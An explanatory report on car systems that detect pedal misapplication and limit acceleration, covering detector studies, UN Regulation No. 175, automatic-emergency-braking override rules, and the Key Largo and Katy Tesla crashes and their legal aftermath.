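Smith applied the recorder method, with all its filters, to the 1,143 filmed crashes. The method flagged 145 of them, and eight of those, about one in 18, were confirmed pedal errors. It missed the other five errors because, to avoid flagging normal starts, it excluded cars that had come to a complete stop in the previous five seconds.

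Overall, the method classified 87.6 percent of the crashes correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would have scored 98.9 percent. Smith designed the method for sorting crash records, and it uses the type of crash as a clue, which a car cannot know in advance. Its accuracy therefore doesn't directly measure what a system in a car could do.

A newer detector for electric buses has much better figures, but they are based on weaker data. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Electric Bus Pedal Misapplication Detection Based on Phase Space Reconstruction Method*, converted readings of speed, motor torque, pedal movement and steering into images and trained a neural network to classify them. The network was right 97.58 percent of the time. The published scores imply that it misclassified four of 254 normal braking sequences (1.6 percent) as errors and missed three of 35 errors.

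About 50 hours of recordings from buses in service contained no pedal errors, so the researchers staged some. One professional driver performed 24 on a closed track, following instructions to press the accelerator with the force and speed of emergency braking. An image-generating program then created 136 more examples from those 24. The test set contained 35 errors, so at least 11 were artificial. A high score on this test shows that the network can recognize that driver's staged errors, but it may do worse with a frightened driver who presses the wrong pedal by mistake.

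The comparison was also too easy a test for a system that must decide when to refuse acceleration. Lyu and colleagues compared staged errors with normal braking, but a wrongful refusal would affect drivers who are accelerating hard on purpose. Each sequence also included the first second after the press, but over half the drivers in Smith and colleagues' recorder study had less than two seconds before they hit something.

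Cameras pointed at the driver's feet could add evidence. Choi and Gil (2026), in *Optimizing CNN Class Granularity for Power-Efficient Edge AI*, trained networks on 24,743 pedal images from 15 vehicle models and got the best results when the network distinguished only between brake and accelerator. Such a network could help settle disputes after a crash, but it would add little to a live detector, because the pedal sensors already register which pedal is down.

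The foot's movement before the press may be more informative. *Quantifying Drivers Foot Movements and Pedal Misapplication Errors*, a University of Washington doctoral thesis, concludes that software could detect a potential error early enough in that movement to alert the driver. But the thesis's parking study, which combined a tight maneuver with a sudden event, produced no pedal errors.

Researchers have repeatedly used staged mistakes. *An Overview and Testing of Pedal Misapplication Systems* (Harrington, Takbhate and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of five cars, using a quick press of the accelerator while each car faced a stationary pedestrian or vehicle target. Such tests can measure how often a car catches an error, but not how often it would refuse a driver who meant to accelerate. More experiments are planned, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 175* lists a driving-simulator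 scenario that industry associations submitted to UN discussions in March 2026.

### Why most interventions can be wrong

Even an accurate detector will mostly intervene against deliberate presses if mistakes are rare enough. Suppose that one in 10,000 hard presses near an obstacle is a mistake, and that a detector catches 90 percent of the mistakes and misfires on 0.1 percent of the deliberate presses. It would intervene against about 11 deliberate presses for every mistake it caught. These numbers are hypothetical, but the same calculation applies to any real system.

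A million hard presses would include 100 mistakes and 999,900 deliberate presses. The detector would catch 90 of the mistakes and wrongly block about 1,000 of the deliberate presses, so about 8 percent of its roughly 1,090 interventions would be correct.

Catching more mistakes hardly changes the share of interventions that are correct. If the detector caught all 100 mistakes, only 9 percent of its interventions would be correct. Cutting the misfire rate to 0.01 percent instead would raise the share to 47 percent. With the bus detector, which has a misfire rate of 1.6 percent and catches 91 percent of mistakes, fewer than one intervention in 100 would be correct.

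The other way to raise the share is to use the detector where mistakes are more common. If one hard press in 1,000 were a mistake, the original detector would be right about 47 percent of the presses it flagged. Toyota's function similarly runs only when the driver unlocks the car with a special key, which the company offers to customers who are worried about their driving. If those customers press the wrong pedal more often than others do, the same hard press is more likely to be a mistake when it comes from one of them.

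### How probable a mistake has to be

Whether an 8 percent success rate is good enough depends on *H*, the harm of obeying a mistaken press, and *C*, the harm of refusing a deliberate one. Let *p* be the probability that a press is mistaken, given all the evidence.

If the car obeys, the expected harm is *p* × *H*. If it overrules the driver, the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *C*, assuming that the intervention prevents all the harm of a mistaken press. Overruling is better when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which rearranges to:

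*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If a mistaken press does 100 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1 percent, and 8 percent is well above it. In the example, the detector prevents 90 mistakes that would each do 100 units of harm, or 9,000 units in total, and causes about 1,000 units. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50 percent. The detector then prevents 90 units of harm and still causes about 1,000, so it should be switched off.

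Interventions in real cars rarely prevent all the harm, especially if the car cuts power without braking. In Smith's simulations, which mostly involved errors at road speeds, the most sensitive versions cut power in 28.9 percent of cases but avoided the crash in at most 1.5 percent. Many of the other cars still crashed, some of them later or at lower speed. If an intervention prevents only a fraction *e* of the harm, the threshold becomes *C* / (*C* + *eH*).

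| Harm of obeying a mistaken press, relative to refusing a deliberate one | Threshold if the intervention prevents all the harm | Threshold if it prevents a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 91% |
| 10 times | 9.1% | 50% |
| 100 times | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 1.0% |

If a mistaken press does 100 times as much harm as wrongly overruling a deliberate one, a detector that is right in 8 percent of its interventions prevents far more harm than it causes, provided the interventions always work. If they remove only a tenth of the harm from a mistaken press, the detector causes slightly more harm than it prevents. Better brakes can therefore justify a more sensitive detector.

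The 8 percent is also an average over many interventions, while the rule applies to each press. Some interventions might follow a sudden stab at the pedal in a parking space, where a mistake is very likely. Others might involve a driver slowly climbing a curb, where the probability of a mistake is well below 1 percent. The car should obey the driver on the curb even if the detector does more good than harm overall.

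The harm of wrongly refusing to accelerate also depends on where the car is. In a parking space, the driver usually loses a few seconds. Halfway across a junction, with a truck approaching, the refusal could be as deadly as the crash it was meant to prevent. The threshold for cutting the power there is close to 50 percent, so an 8 percent chance that the press is a mistake doesn't justify it.

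## Systems that limit acceleration after a pedal error

Pedal-error systems on sale today mostly work when the car is stopped or moving very slowly, with something close in front of it or behind it. Wrongly limiting acceleration in these situations usually does little harm, so the software can act on fairly weak evidence of a mistake. But the systems miss errors at higher speeds or with open space ahead.

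### From detection to release

Most designs first use ultrasonic sensors, cameras or radar to check for obstacles in the car's path. The controller then evaluates the sensor data together with the car's speed, gear and pedal position, according to EVKX's *Pedal Misapplication Prevention*, a guide to electric-car technology. If the combination suggests a mistake, the car can warn the driver, limit the power or brake.

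A warning alone achieves little, because a driver who presses the accelerator by mistake believes they are braking. An instruction to brake may only make them press harder. A message that mentions the accelerator is more useful, but the driver still has to understand it and move their foot, often within about a second.

Cutting the power takes effect faster than braking, but the car keeps rolling. If a car starts 1.5 meters from a wall and accelerates at 3 m/s² at full power, it hits the wall after one second at 10.8 km/h (7 mph). If the system cuts the power after half a second, the car is moving at 5.4 km/h with about 1.1 meters left, so it rolls into the wall at roughly that speed. If the system also brakes firmly, the car can stop about 60 centimeters short of the wall, even if the brakes take a fifth of a second to build pressure.

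In tests of five cars, Harrington and colleagues recorded separately whether and when each car limited power, whether it gave a collision warning, and whether it braked to a stop before hitting the target. The cars were a 2023 BMW iX, a 2020 Tesla Model 3 and three Subarus (a 2014 Forester, a 2020 Outback and a 2023 Ascent). The sample therefore represents Subaru much better than the market as a whole.

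Designers must also decide when the system should restore accelerator control. If it does so while the driver is still pressing the accelerator, mistaking it for the brake, the car surges again. Some of the episodes Schmidt reviewed lasted 12 seconds, so cutting power for one or two seconds might only delay the crash.

A system that the driver cannot override could trap someone who has good reason to accelerate. The cameras in Subaru's EyeSight safety system, for example, may treat a lowered railway crossing gate as an obstacle. Subaru's manuals advise a driver caught on the crossing to stay calm and either keep pressing the accelerator or switch the function off.

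Holding the accelerator down is a simple way to insist on accelerating, and a driver in an emergency might do it without having read the manual. But drivers who mistake the accelerator for the brake also hold it down. Requiring the driver to lift off and press again would not reliably separate the two cases either, since the driver in the Seoul City Hall crash repeatedly pressed and released the accelerator. Using an off switch shows intent much more clearly, but a driver on a railway crossing may not have time to find it.

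### Detecting an obstacle or a pattern of pedal use

Japan's industry standard for these devices, JASO C 306, is written for situations where the car could hit an obstacle. The 2023 text describes a device that limits acceleration to reduce the damage from collisions with obstacles, meaning vehicles and structures such as walls. JASO C 307, the companion test method, gained pedestrian tests in 2025.

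Obstacle-based systems still vary widely. In May 2026, CLEPA, which represents European parts suppliers, gave UN negotiators a list of cars with pedal-error systems. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), an index of regulatory documents, summarizes the differences. Some cars use ultrasonic sensors, and others use radar or one or two cameras. Not all the systems work in both forward and reverse, and only some also brake at low speed. Manufacturers define performance differently, so buyers can't compare their published figures.

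Subaru, Tesla and Toyota have made different choices:

- Subaru's EyeSight uses a pair of cameras behind the windshield. When the car is stationary or moving slowly and the driver presses the accelerator harder than the situation calls for, it limits engine output if the cameras detect an obstacle ahead.
- Tesla's Obstacle-Aware Acceleration works in Drive or Reverse below about 16 km/h (10 mph). It reduces motor torque and sometimes brakes. Tesla tells owners that the feature is meant to make an impact less severe, and that it may not prevent one. Drivers can turn it off in the settings.
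- Toyota's Intelligent Clearance Sonar uses ultrasonic sensors in the bumpers to detect nearby objects such as walls, and it can both limit power and brake.

Toyota's special-key function, by contrast, detects only abnormal accelerator use. Without an obstacle, there is no particular point at which the car must stop, but limiting the power can still give the driver time to notice the mistake. At the acceleration in the earlier example, three seconds on the wrong pedal would take a car 13.5 meters and bring it to 32 km/h (20 mph). If the system limited acceleration to a sixth of that, the car would travel just over 2 meters and reach about 5 km/h.

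The two designs also block deliberate presses for different reasons. An obstacle-based system does so when its sensors misread the surroundings, perhaps by mistaking a steep ramp or a hanging branch for a barrier. A system based on pedal patterns does so when the driver behaves unusually, such as by stamping on the pedal to enter a small gap in traffic. Requiring both kinds of evidence before limiting acceleration would block fewer deliberate presses, but the system would then miss every pedal error with no obstacle in range. Limiting acceleration when either kind is present would catch more errors but also block more deliberate presses.

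### UN Regulation No. 175

Japan proposed international rules for these systems in September 2022, and the idea of overruling the driver caused immediate disagreement. According to GlobalAutoRegs, OICA, the international carmakers' association, said that regulators had so far not accepted this for simpler systems such as automatic emergency braking (AEB), and asked whether guidelines might be enough. Germany's expert said the systems needed regulation because they could overrule the driver.

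Other countries questioned whether the rules were necessary or safe. France asked about false positives, meaning interventions when the driver had made no mistake. Sweden asked whether the existing AEB regulations could address pedal errors instead. That would have meant reversing the accelerator's usual priority over AEB in situations where pedal errors occur. The United States wanted data on costs and benefits.

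Regulation No. 175 took effect on June 23, 2025. The United Nations (2024) lists 59 parties that apply it, including the European Union, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Australia, but not the United States, Canada or China. The parties recognize one another's approvals under the regulation, and each decides whether to make the system compulsory.

The original version of UN Regulation No. 175 covers passenger cars that have fewer than ten seats and can be driven without operating a clutch. Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) describes the main test in *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置について（UN-R175関係）* (2025). The car stands 1.0 or 1.5 meters from an obstacle with the brake on, and then the tester pushes the accelerator all the way down. The car passes if it does not hit the obstacle, or if it hits it at no more than 8 km/h (5 mph) and at least 30 percent slower than it would have without the system.

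MLIT defines the reduction as (*V*₀ − *V*) / *V*₀, where *V*₀ is the speed without the system and *V* is the speed with it. The effect of the two limits depends on how quickly the car accelerates. A car that accelerates from rest at a constant rate *a* over a distance *d* reaches the obstacle at √(2*ad*). The table applies this formula to a moderately quick car and a quicker one, ignoring any delay before full power.

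| Acceleration | Distance to obstacle | Time to impact without the system | Impact speed without the system | Highest impact speed that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 1.0 m | 0.8 s | 8.8 km/h | 6.2 km/h |
| 3 m/s² | 1.5 m | 1.0 s | 10.8 km/h | 7.6 km/h |
| 5 m/s² | 1.0 m | 0.6 s | 11.4 km/h | 8.0 km/h |
| 5 m/s² | 1.5 m | 0.8 s | 13.9 km/h | 8.0 km/h |

The 30 percent rule is stricter for cars that would otherwise hit the obstacle at less than about 11.4 km/h, and the 8 km/h cap is stricter above that speed. Cutting speed by 30 percent removes about half of the impact energy. The quicker car must lose 43 percent of its speed in the 1.5-meter test, which removes about two-thirds.

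A car can therefore pass without using its brakes, which keeps the technology cheap enough for small cars. But a car that passes can still hit whatever is in front of it. In the earlier example, the car that cut its power after half a second but didn't brake hit the wall at 5.4 km/h, half its speed without the system.

The regulation also requires a visual warning to the driver. MLIT's rules for switching the system off require the car to show the driver that it is off and the manufacturer to meet conditions for it to come back on. These rules matter for a driver who switches the system off to climb a ramp and then forgets that it is off. MLIT's outline does not describe any pedal movement that must let a driver override an intervention, or any test that the system does not intervene when the driver presses the accelerator deliberately.

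### The 2026 amendments and Japan's mandate

In June 2025, the same month the regulation took effect, UN members adopted a stricter version, the 01 series of amendments. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R175* (2025), all 37 parties present voted in favor, but OICA, which has no vote, opposed extending the rules to goods vehicles. The amendments took effect on January 11, 2026.

The most important addition is a test in which the car is already creeping, as an automatic does when the driver eases off the brake. Many parking errors probably begin this way, as the driver rolls toward a space and tries to slow down. MLIT summarized the changes when it adopted them into Japanese law in January 2026.

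| | Original regulation | 01 series |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles (no clutch pedal) | Passenger cars with fewer than 10 seats | The same cars, plus goods vehicles up to 3.5 tonnes |
| Obstacles | Vehicles and walls | Vehicles, walls and pedestrians |
| State of the car at the start | Standing still | Standing still or creeping |
| Result required from a standstill | No collision, or an impact at no more than 8 km/h and at least 30% slower | Unchanged |
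| Result required from a creep | None | No collision, or limited acceleration by the moment of impact |
| Compulsory in Japan for new models | September 2028 (imports: September 2029) | September 2030 |
| Compulsory in Japan for models already in production | No date in the ministry's outline | September 2032 |

The creep requirement sets no maximum impact speed, perhaps because the system has so little time to act. A car rolling at 6 km/h when the driver floors the accelerator covers one meter in about 0.4 seconds, half the time it needs from a standstill, assuming it accelerates like the slower car above. In November 2025, MLIT described a stricter requirement, under which the car had to have stopped accelerating by the moment of impact. The final version, in MLIT's *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準（R175-01）の概要*, requires only that the car limit its acceleration by then.

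Under the final wording, a car could creep into a pedestrian and still comply, as long as it had begun to limit its power. That is better than hitting the pedestrian under full power, but most buyers would expect much more from a system that detects people.

Japan's mandate should not require much new hardware. VOI's *Japan To Require Vehicle Gas Pedal Safety Devices Starting In 2028*, citing the news agency Kyodo, reported that most cars built in Japan in recent years already had such a device. However, none of these devices had been certified under the UN regulation by May 2026, so they might not pass.

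According to Asia Business Daily's *Mandatory Pedal Misoperation Prevention Devices for New Cars Starting in 2029*, South Korea's transport ministry proposed in October 2025 to require the systems in passenger cars from January 2029, and in vans, trucks and special vehicles of up to 3.5 tonnes from January 2030. The ministry considered Japan's dates when choosing its own.

### Real crashes that fall outside the test

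According to GlobalAutoRegs, Canada compared the UN test with recordings of 14 collisions caused by pedal misapplication and reported at a November 2025 meeting that only a few would have triggered a system built to the regulation's requirements. Transport Canada's revised analysis, *ACPE* (2026), found that none would have.

Fourteen crashes are a small sample, and Canada may have chosen cases with good recordings or serious damage. But the British crashes that Ekambaram and colleagues studied support the same conclusion. Those cars traveled an average of 23 meters after the error, compared with 1.5 meters in the test. A few long runs raise that average, but a car that starts 1.5 meters from a wall still could not reach the British cars' average impact speed of 31 km/h before hitting it.

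The test also uses a more extreme pedal input than many real errors involve. Only two of the 13 drivers in Smith's filmed cases pushed the accelerator to the floor. A manufacturer could pass the test with software that responds only to a full press, which would miss the other 11.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's expert raised another type of error in 2023, in which the driver presses both pedals. Brake-throttle override should already cut the power in many of these cases, although some versions allow both inputs at very low speed. A pedal-error system could cover those low-speed cases, provided it does not treat any touch of the brake as proof that the driver is in control.

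Existing systems might still have helped in Canada's 14 crashes, because the regulation sets only a minimum and manufacturers may design their systems to act at greater distances or on gentler presses. To find out what current products do, Transport Canada tested a 2025 Tesla Model 3, Subaru Forester and Toyota Crown Signia under the UN procedures and recreated six of the crash scenarios. It then proposed more research on obstacles beyond 1.5 meters and on how far and how fast drivers press the pedal.

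Extending the distance would mean the system could prevent more real crashes, but it would also be more likely to refuse acceleration wrongly. Drivers rarely want full power with a wall one meter ahead. At 10 meters, the object is often another car that has started to move away from a traffic light, and a quick start behind it is normal. The software would have to predict whether the gap will open, so it would need better sensors than a parking system does.

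### Results in everyday use

In its own study of parking accidents, which covered about 60,000 Alphard, Vellfire and Prius cars, Toyota found that its obstacle-based system, Intelligent Clearance Sonar, reduced pedal-error accidents by about 70 percent and reversing accidents by about 40 percent. Some reduction is plausible, because the system is designed for these low-speed collisions.

The size of the effect is less certain. Japanese police record roughly 40 pedal-error crashes a year per million licence holders. At that rate, 60,000 drivers would have two or three a year, so Toyota's study must have either included many minor collisions that police never recorded or based its estimate on very few events. Owners of cars with the system may also differ from other owners in age or where they park.

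A 70 percent reduction in parking accidents does not imply an equal reduction in deaths from pedal error, because the worst crashes tend to involve long distances and high speeds, where a parking system has little influence. A better comparison for deaths and serious injuries would match cars with and without the system by driver age and distance driven, and count police-recorded crashes of every type.

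Toyota's accident figures also don't count unwanted interventions. Insurers and police are unlikely to have this number, since a driver who loses power for two seconds in a parking space has nothing to claim or report. Complaints would reveal only the most alarming cases. Manufacturers could make a better estimate using data from connected cars, which can record every intervention, but someone would still have to judge which pedal presses were deliberate. One approach would be to check whether the driver accelerated again in the same direction after the system had stopped intervening and the driver had had time to look around.

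Without such a count, the accident figures cannot show how many drivers the system overrode for each crash it prevented. That ratio will matter more if regulators require the systems to work at greater distances and on open roads.

### Negotiations over a global regulation

Regulation No. 175 falls under a 1958 treaty that has governments approve vehicle types before sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the US expert asked in 2022 why Japan wanted to use that treaty. A global technical regulation, made under a separate 1998 agreement, can suit both systems. In December 2024, Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States requested permission to develop one, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a draft UN GTR on Acceleration Control for Pedal Error*.

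The main dispute is over how much the first version of the global rules should require. It could copy Regulation No. 175, which would quickly give manufacturers one set of requirements, or the rules could be introduced in phases, with broader requirements added later. Canada has led the research into broader criteria. If the global rules go further than Regulation No. 175, the negotiators may amend the regulation to match, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Countries that already apply it could then face stricter requirements soon after introducing the current ones.

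Much of the basic evidence is still missing. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a March 2026 list of research questions includes the systems' cost, the conditions that should trigger them and their philosophy of control. South Korea's vehicle testing institute is collecting data on how quickly older people press the pedals in normal driving, but does not expect to present results in 2026. It is also analyzing recorder data from nine crashes in which manufacturers found no vehicle defect. The two studies could show how much mistaken and ordinary presses overlap. However, nine crashes will allow only a rough estimate, and the manufacturers had an interest in blaming the driver.

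Japan and Canada planned more vehicle tests for the second half of 2026. Japan planned to test two small cars, the Suzuki Swift and Daihatsu Move, varying the distance and pedal speed to find the limits at which their systems respond, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Canada planned to test a 2026 Passport, Solterra and Prius, including how ultrasonic sensors respond to different materials. A soft or angled surface can return an echo too weak for a parking sensor to detect, so a car that stops for a flat test wall may not stop for a hedge.

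Canada also planned to test for false positives. In July 2026, it told the other negotiators that the test procedures still had to be defined and should try to provoke unwanted interventions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. France had asked about false positives nearly four years earlier. A useful test would include a curb climb, a steep driveway and a quick start behind a departing car, with the range of pedal speeds that ordinary drivers use. A manufacturer that made its system more sensitive to pass the obstacle tests would then have to show that the system had not become a nuisance or a danger.

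GlobalAutoRegs' *Acceleration Control for Pedal Error (GTR)* (2026) reports that in September the group discussed unwarranted activation at intersections and railway crossings. Wrongly limiting acceleration at either could be deadly. The car could use maps to detect that it is on a crossing, but maps can be out of date, and a position error of a few meters could switch off protection in a neighboring parking lot. A simpler safeguard would be to limit power only partly, so that a driver who keeps pressing the accelerator can still slowly drive clear.

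The agenda for the group's November meeting listed research outcomes and "possible conclusions". The next meeting is scheduled for January 12 to 14, 2027, in Japan, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

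## When the accelerator cancels automated braking

Above parking speeds, most automatic emergency braking (AEB) and driver-assistance systems treat a firm press of the accelerator as deliberate and stop braking. A driver who stamps on the accelerator by mistake may therefore cancel the braking that could have prevented the crash.

### Why a firm press usually wins

Under SAE's guidance, drivers decide when to use driver assistance and when to override it, as Tesla (2025) argued in a court filing about a fatal crash in Florida. A car that kept braking while the driver pressed the accelerator would override a decision for which the driver is responsible. Pressing the accelerator is also the quickest way to cancel automated braking that starts for no reason.

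With automatic emergency braking (AEB), pressing the accelerator is also evidence of what the driver intends. A driver who accelerates just after a collision warning has probably seen the obstacle and plans to steer around it. But this inference is wrong if the driver pressed the wrong pedal or lost consciousness with a foot on the accelerator.

Even a light press on the accelerator stops cruise control from braking. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida gives an unusually detailed account of how this worked in Tesla's 2019 Model S. After the driver had pressed the accelerator for six seconds, a dashboard message warned that cruise control would not brake. The steering assistance kept working, and Autopilot, Tesla's name for the combined system, stayed engaged with the pedal 20 percent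 of the way down.

Pressing the accelerator cancelled only part of the automation. The driver took over control of the speed while the car kept steering, and the main sign of the change was a line of text. A driver watching the road might miss the message, or might see it and forget it a minute later.

AEB can require a firmer press of the accelerator, such as a kick-down, to cancel the braking, so that a resting foot does not cancel it. This delays an alert driver very little. However, it does little about pedal errors, because many drivers who press the accelerator by mistake push it to the floor, which would pass any threshold that a deliberate press could pass.

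### What the AEB and driver-assistance rules require

The original text of *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), which covers AEB in cars and vans, requires for approval that the driver be able to interrupt both the collision warning and the braking. The driver may do so by "any positive action" that indicates awareness of the emergency, and the regulation's examples are a kick-down and using the indicator.

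The manufacturer lists the driver actions that interrupt automated braking and gives the list to the body that tests the car. The rule's paragraph on interruption doesn't specify a pedal position, speed of movement or minimum duration. It also doesn't require braking to resume if the driver releases the pedal while the obstacle is still there. Two cars can therefore meet the same rule but respond quite differently to the same pedal input.

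The kick-down example is hard to reconcile with what UN negotiators later wrote about pedal errors. Under Regulation No. 152, pushing the accelerator to the floor can count as proof that the driver understands the situation, but in the main test under Regulation No. 175, the tester does the same thing to imitate a driver who doesn't realize their mistake.

The two rules mostly apply at different speeds. The pedal-error tests start with the car standing still or creeping, while AEB has to work between 10 and 60 km/h (6 and 37 mph) for vehicles ahead and between 20 and 60 km/h for pedestrians. A driver who presses the accelerator by mistake at 30 km/h gets little protection from either rule, because the car is moving too fast for the pedal-error tests and the AEB rule allows the accelerator to cancel the braking.

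Regulation No. 152 is much stricter about switching AEB off than about cancelling an intervention with the accelerator. If a car has an off switch, using it must take at least two deliberate actions, the switch must not work above 10 km/h, and AEB must come back on the next time the car starts. These conditions guard against drivers switching AEB off by accident or forgetting to switch it back on. Yet one push of the accelerator can cancel an intervention at any speed. The difference is defensible, since the push affects only one event, but the regulation contains no comparable safeguard against an accidental push.

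Some regulators want to revisit this. In September 2025, Germany suggested that UN experts work on AEB in connection with pedal-error systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations* (2025). France submitted a paper on false activation and driver intervention to the same session. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 152* lists that paper alongside a French proposal to amend the regulation.

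The driver's responsibility under UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver assistance, is a good reason to let the accelerator override cruise control. But it doesn't determine how hard the driver must press, or whether steering assistance should stay on once the driver has taken over the speed.

The American approach puts the emphasis on what the car must do. In its 2023 proposal for the standard that became FMVSS 127, NHTSA set out four requirements for AEB:

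- a collision warning that the driver can see and hear
- automatic braking at any forward speed above 10 km/h when a collision is imminent
- no contact with the vehicle or pedestrian target in track tests
- a notice to the driver if a malfunction prevents the system from meeting the standard

None of the four gives the driver a right to interrupt the braking. The proposed tests covered speeds of up to 80 km/h (50 mph) when the driver does not brake and up to 100 km/h (62 mph) when the driver does. NHTSA says the final rule is meant to reduce deaths and injuries in crashes where drivers brake too weakly or not at all. A driver who floors the accelerator by mistake is not braking at all, but most AEB systems accept that input as an override.

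The UN and US standards address collisions with a vehicle ahead or a pedestrian. Neither is aimed at crashes into a house or the side of a vehicle parked beyond a junction. In two fatal crashes, a Tesla hit one of these obstacles while driver assistance was on and the driver was pressing the accelerator.

### The Key Largo crash

On the night of April 25, 2019, a man was driving his Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, which limited the car to 45 mph (72 km/h) on that kind of road. He pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph (100 km/h). Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it.

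The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign. The car went straight through and hit the side of a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

According to the U.S. District Court, the driver never pressed the accelerator more than 20 percent of the way down, so Autopilot stayed at least partly engaged. A message that cruise control would not brake appeared about 66 seconds before the crash, and the car kept steering throughout. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot shut itself off and displayed a visual alert, without recording a reason.

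The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It sounded no warning and its AEB did not brake, although both could operate at up to 90 mph. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled AEB. AEB might not have braked anyway because, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial* (2025), a Tesla representative had admitted that AEB in 2019 would not respond to a collision at a T-junction.

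This makes the crash a weaker example of an override preventing automated braking than it first appears. Pressing the accelerator raised the speed and stopped cruise control from braking. But cruise control could not recognize a stop sign as a reason to stop, and AEB was designed to brake for the rear of a vehicle in the car's own lane. Even with the driver's foot off the accelerator, the car might well have driven through the junction at 45 mph.

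### *Benavides v. Tesla*

Angulo and the estate of Benavides Leon sued Tesla (*Benavides v. Tesla*). They argued that Autopilot was defectively designed because Tesla let drivers use it on roads for which it was not intended, it did too little to make drivers pay attention, and the car did not brake for obstacles outside its lane. They also argued that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately.

In three months of ownership, the driver had lost access to Autopilot 23 times because the system classified him as inattentive. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot. He had already lost access once on the final trip. The owner's manual restricted the steering function to highways and limited-access roads, but the software let him turn it on elsewhere.

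Mary Cummings, an engineer and former NHTSA adviser who testified for the plaintiffs, called the system defective because Tesla knowingly allowed this. The plaintiffs blamed the crash on complacency, saying the driver had come to expect more from Autopilot than it could do. He testified that he had thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle, but he also accepted that watching the road was his job.

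Tesla replied that the driver alone caused the crash, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped "when the driver was telling it to 'go.'" It said it had tested that year's top-rated cars and found that none could have avoided the collision. It argued that extending AEB to objects outside the lane would have made cars brake for nonexistent threats, which could cause crashes with vehicles behind. Tesla also said the car had detected obstacles through a "shadow mode" that collected data for future features and had no control over the brakes.

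Tesla's position on braking was well supported. Before the trial, one of the plaintiffs' experts acknowledged that he had not conclusively said AEB should have activated. Florida law also requires juries to judge a design by the technology available when the company made the product.

The company also argued, less convincingly, that the driver was driving the car himself in the last 20 seconds because he had his hands on the wheel and his foot on the accelerator. He was controlling the speed, but Autopilot was still steering, which may have helped make it feel safe to look for a phone. Cummings conceded before the trial that nobody could know whether the driver would have reached for it without Autopilot, and drivers of cars with no such system also run that stop sign.

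The two sides described the warnings differently. The pretrial order records no alert between the cruise-control message and the last moments before the crash. Tesla counted one audible alert and four visual ones in the final 75 seconds, including the cruise-control message. None of the alerts warned the driver that the road was about to end, which matters more than how many there were.

In August 2025, the jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to the driver and 33 percent to Tesla. It awarded $59 million to Benavides Leon's parents, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and $70 million to Angulo. Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million, Fortune (2025) reported, and the driver had settled separately.

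Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. It also objected that the jury had heard prejudicial evidence about other crashes, statements by chief executive Elon Musk, and Tesla's handling of the crash data. Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which lists the appeal as pending, objected to what it sees as a new duty to adopt features that are not industry standard. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages.

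Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, Electrek reports. That cut would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to roughly $170 million.

### The Katy crash

The second crash happened in Katy, Texas, at about 8:03 p.m. on June 19, 2026, in daylight and on a dry road. *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents. A 2025 Tesla Model 3 was traveling along a residential street with a 30 mph (48 km/h) limit. The street ends at a junction where drivers must turn right, but the car went straight on and hit a house at more than 70 mph (113 km/h), killing a 76-year-old woman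 inside. The driver had minor injuries.

The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more capable driver-assistance system, which is Level 2 despite its name. Data from the car indicated that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent. Tesla's head of AI software had already said so in June, and gave the speed as 73 mph.

According to court documents described in ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026), the driver was delivering food and had used the system on several trips that day without trouble. The car rolled through a stop sign as the accelerator went down. Within about six seconds, the pedal was fully pressed and the car was doing 73 mph. The driver did not brake or try to steer away, and investigators found no mechanical fault.

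It is not known why the driver pressed the accelerator. He told investigators that he had "passed out" and that his last memory was of a highway he had driven on earlier. Tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or street drugs, but they might not detect a brief faint. Investigators also noted that he had searched online for complaints that the system drove too cautiously. That could suggest he pressed the pedal deliberately, but it wouldn't explain why he didn't brake or turn as the car approached the house. He may also have pressed the accelerator by mistake while trying to brake, but no published evidence shows that he was trying to brake.

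Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on July 1. He had not entered a plea by mid-July, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). The NTSB has not determined the probable cause of the crash, and NHTSA is investigating separately.

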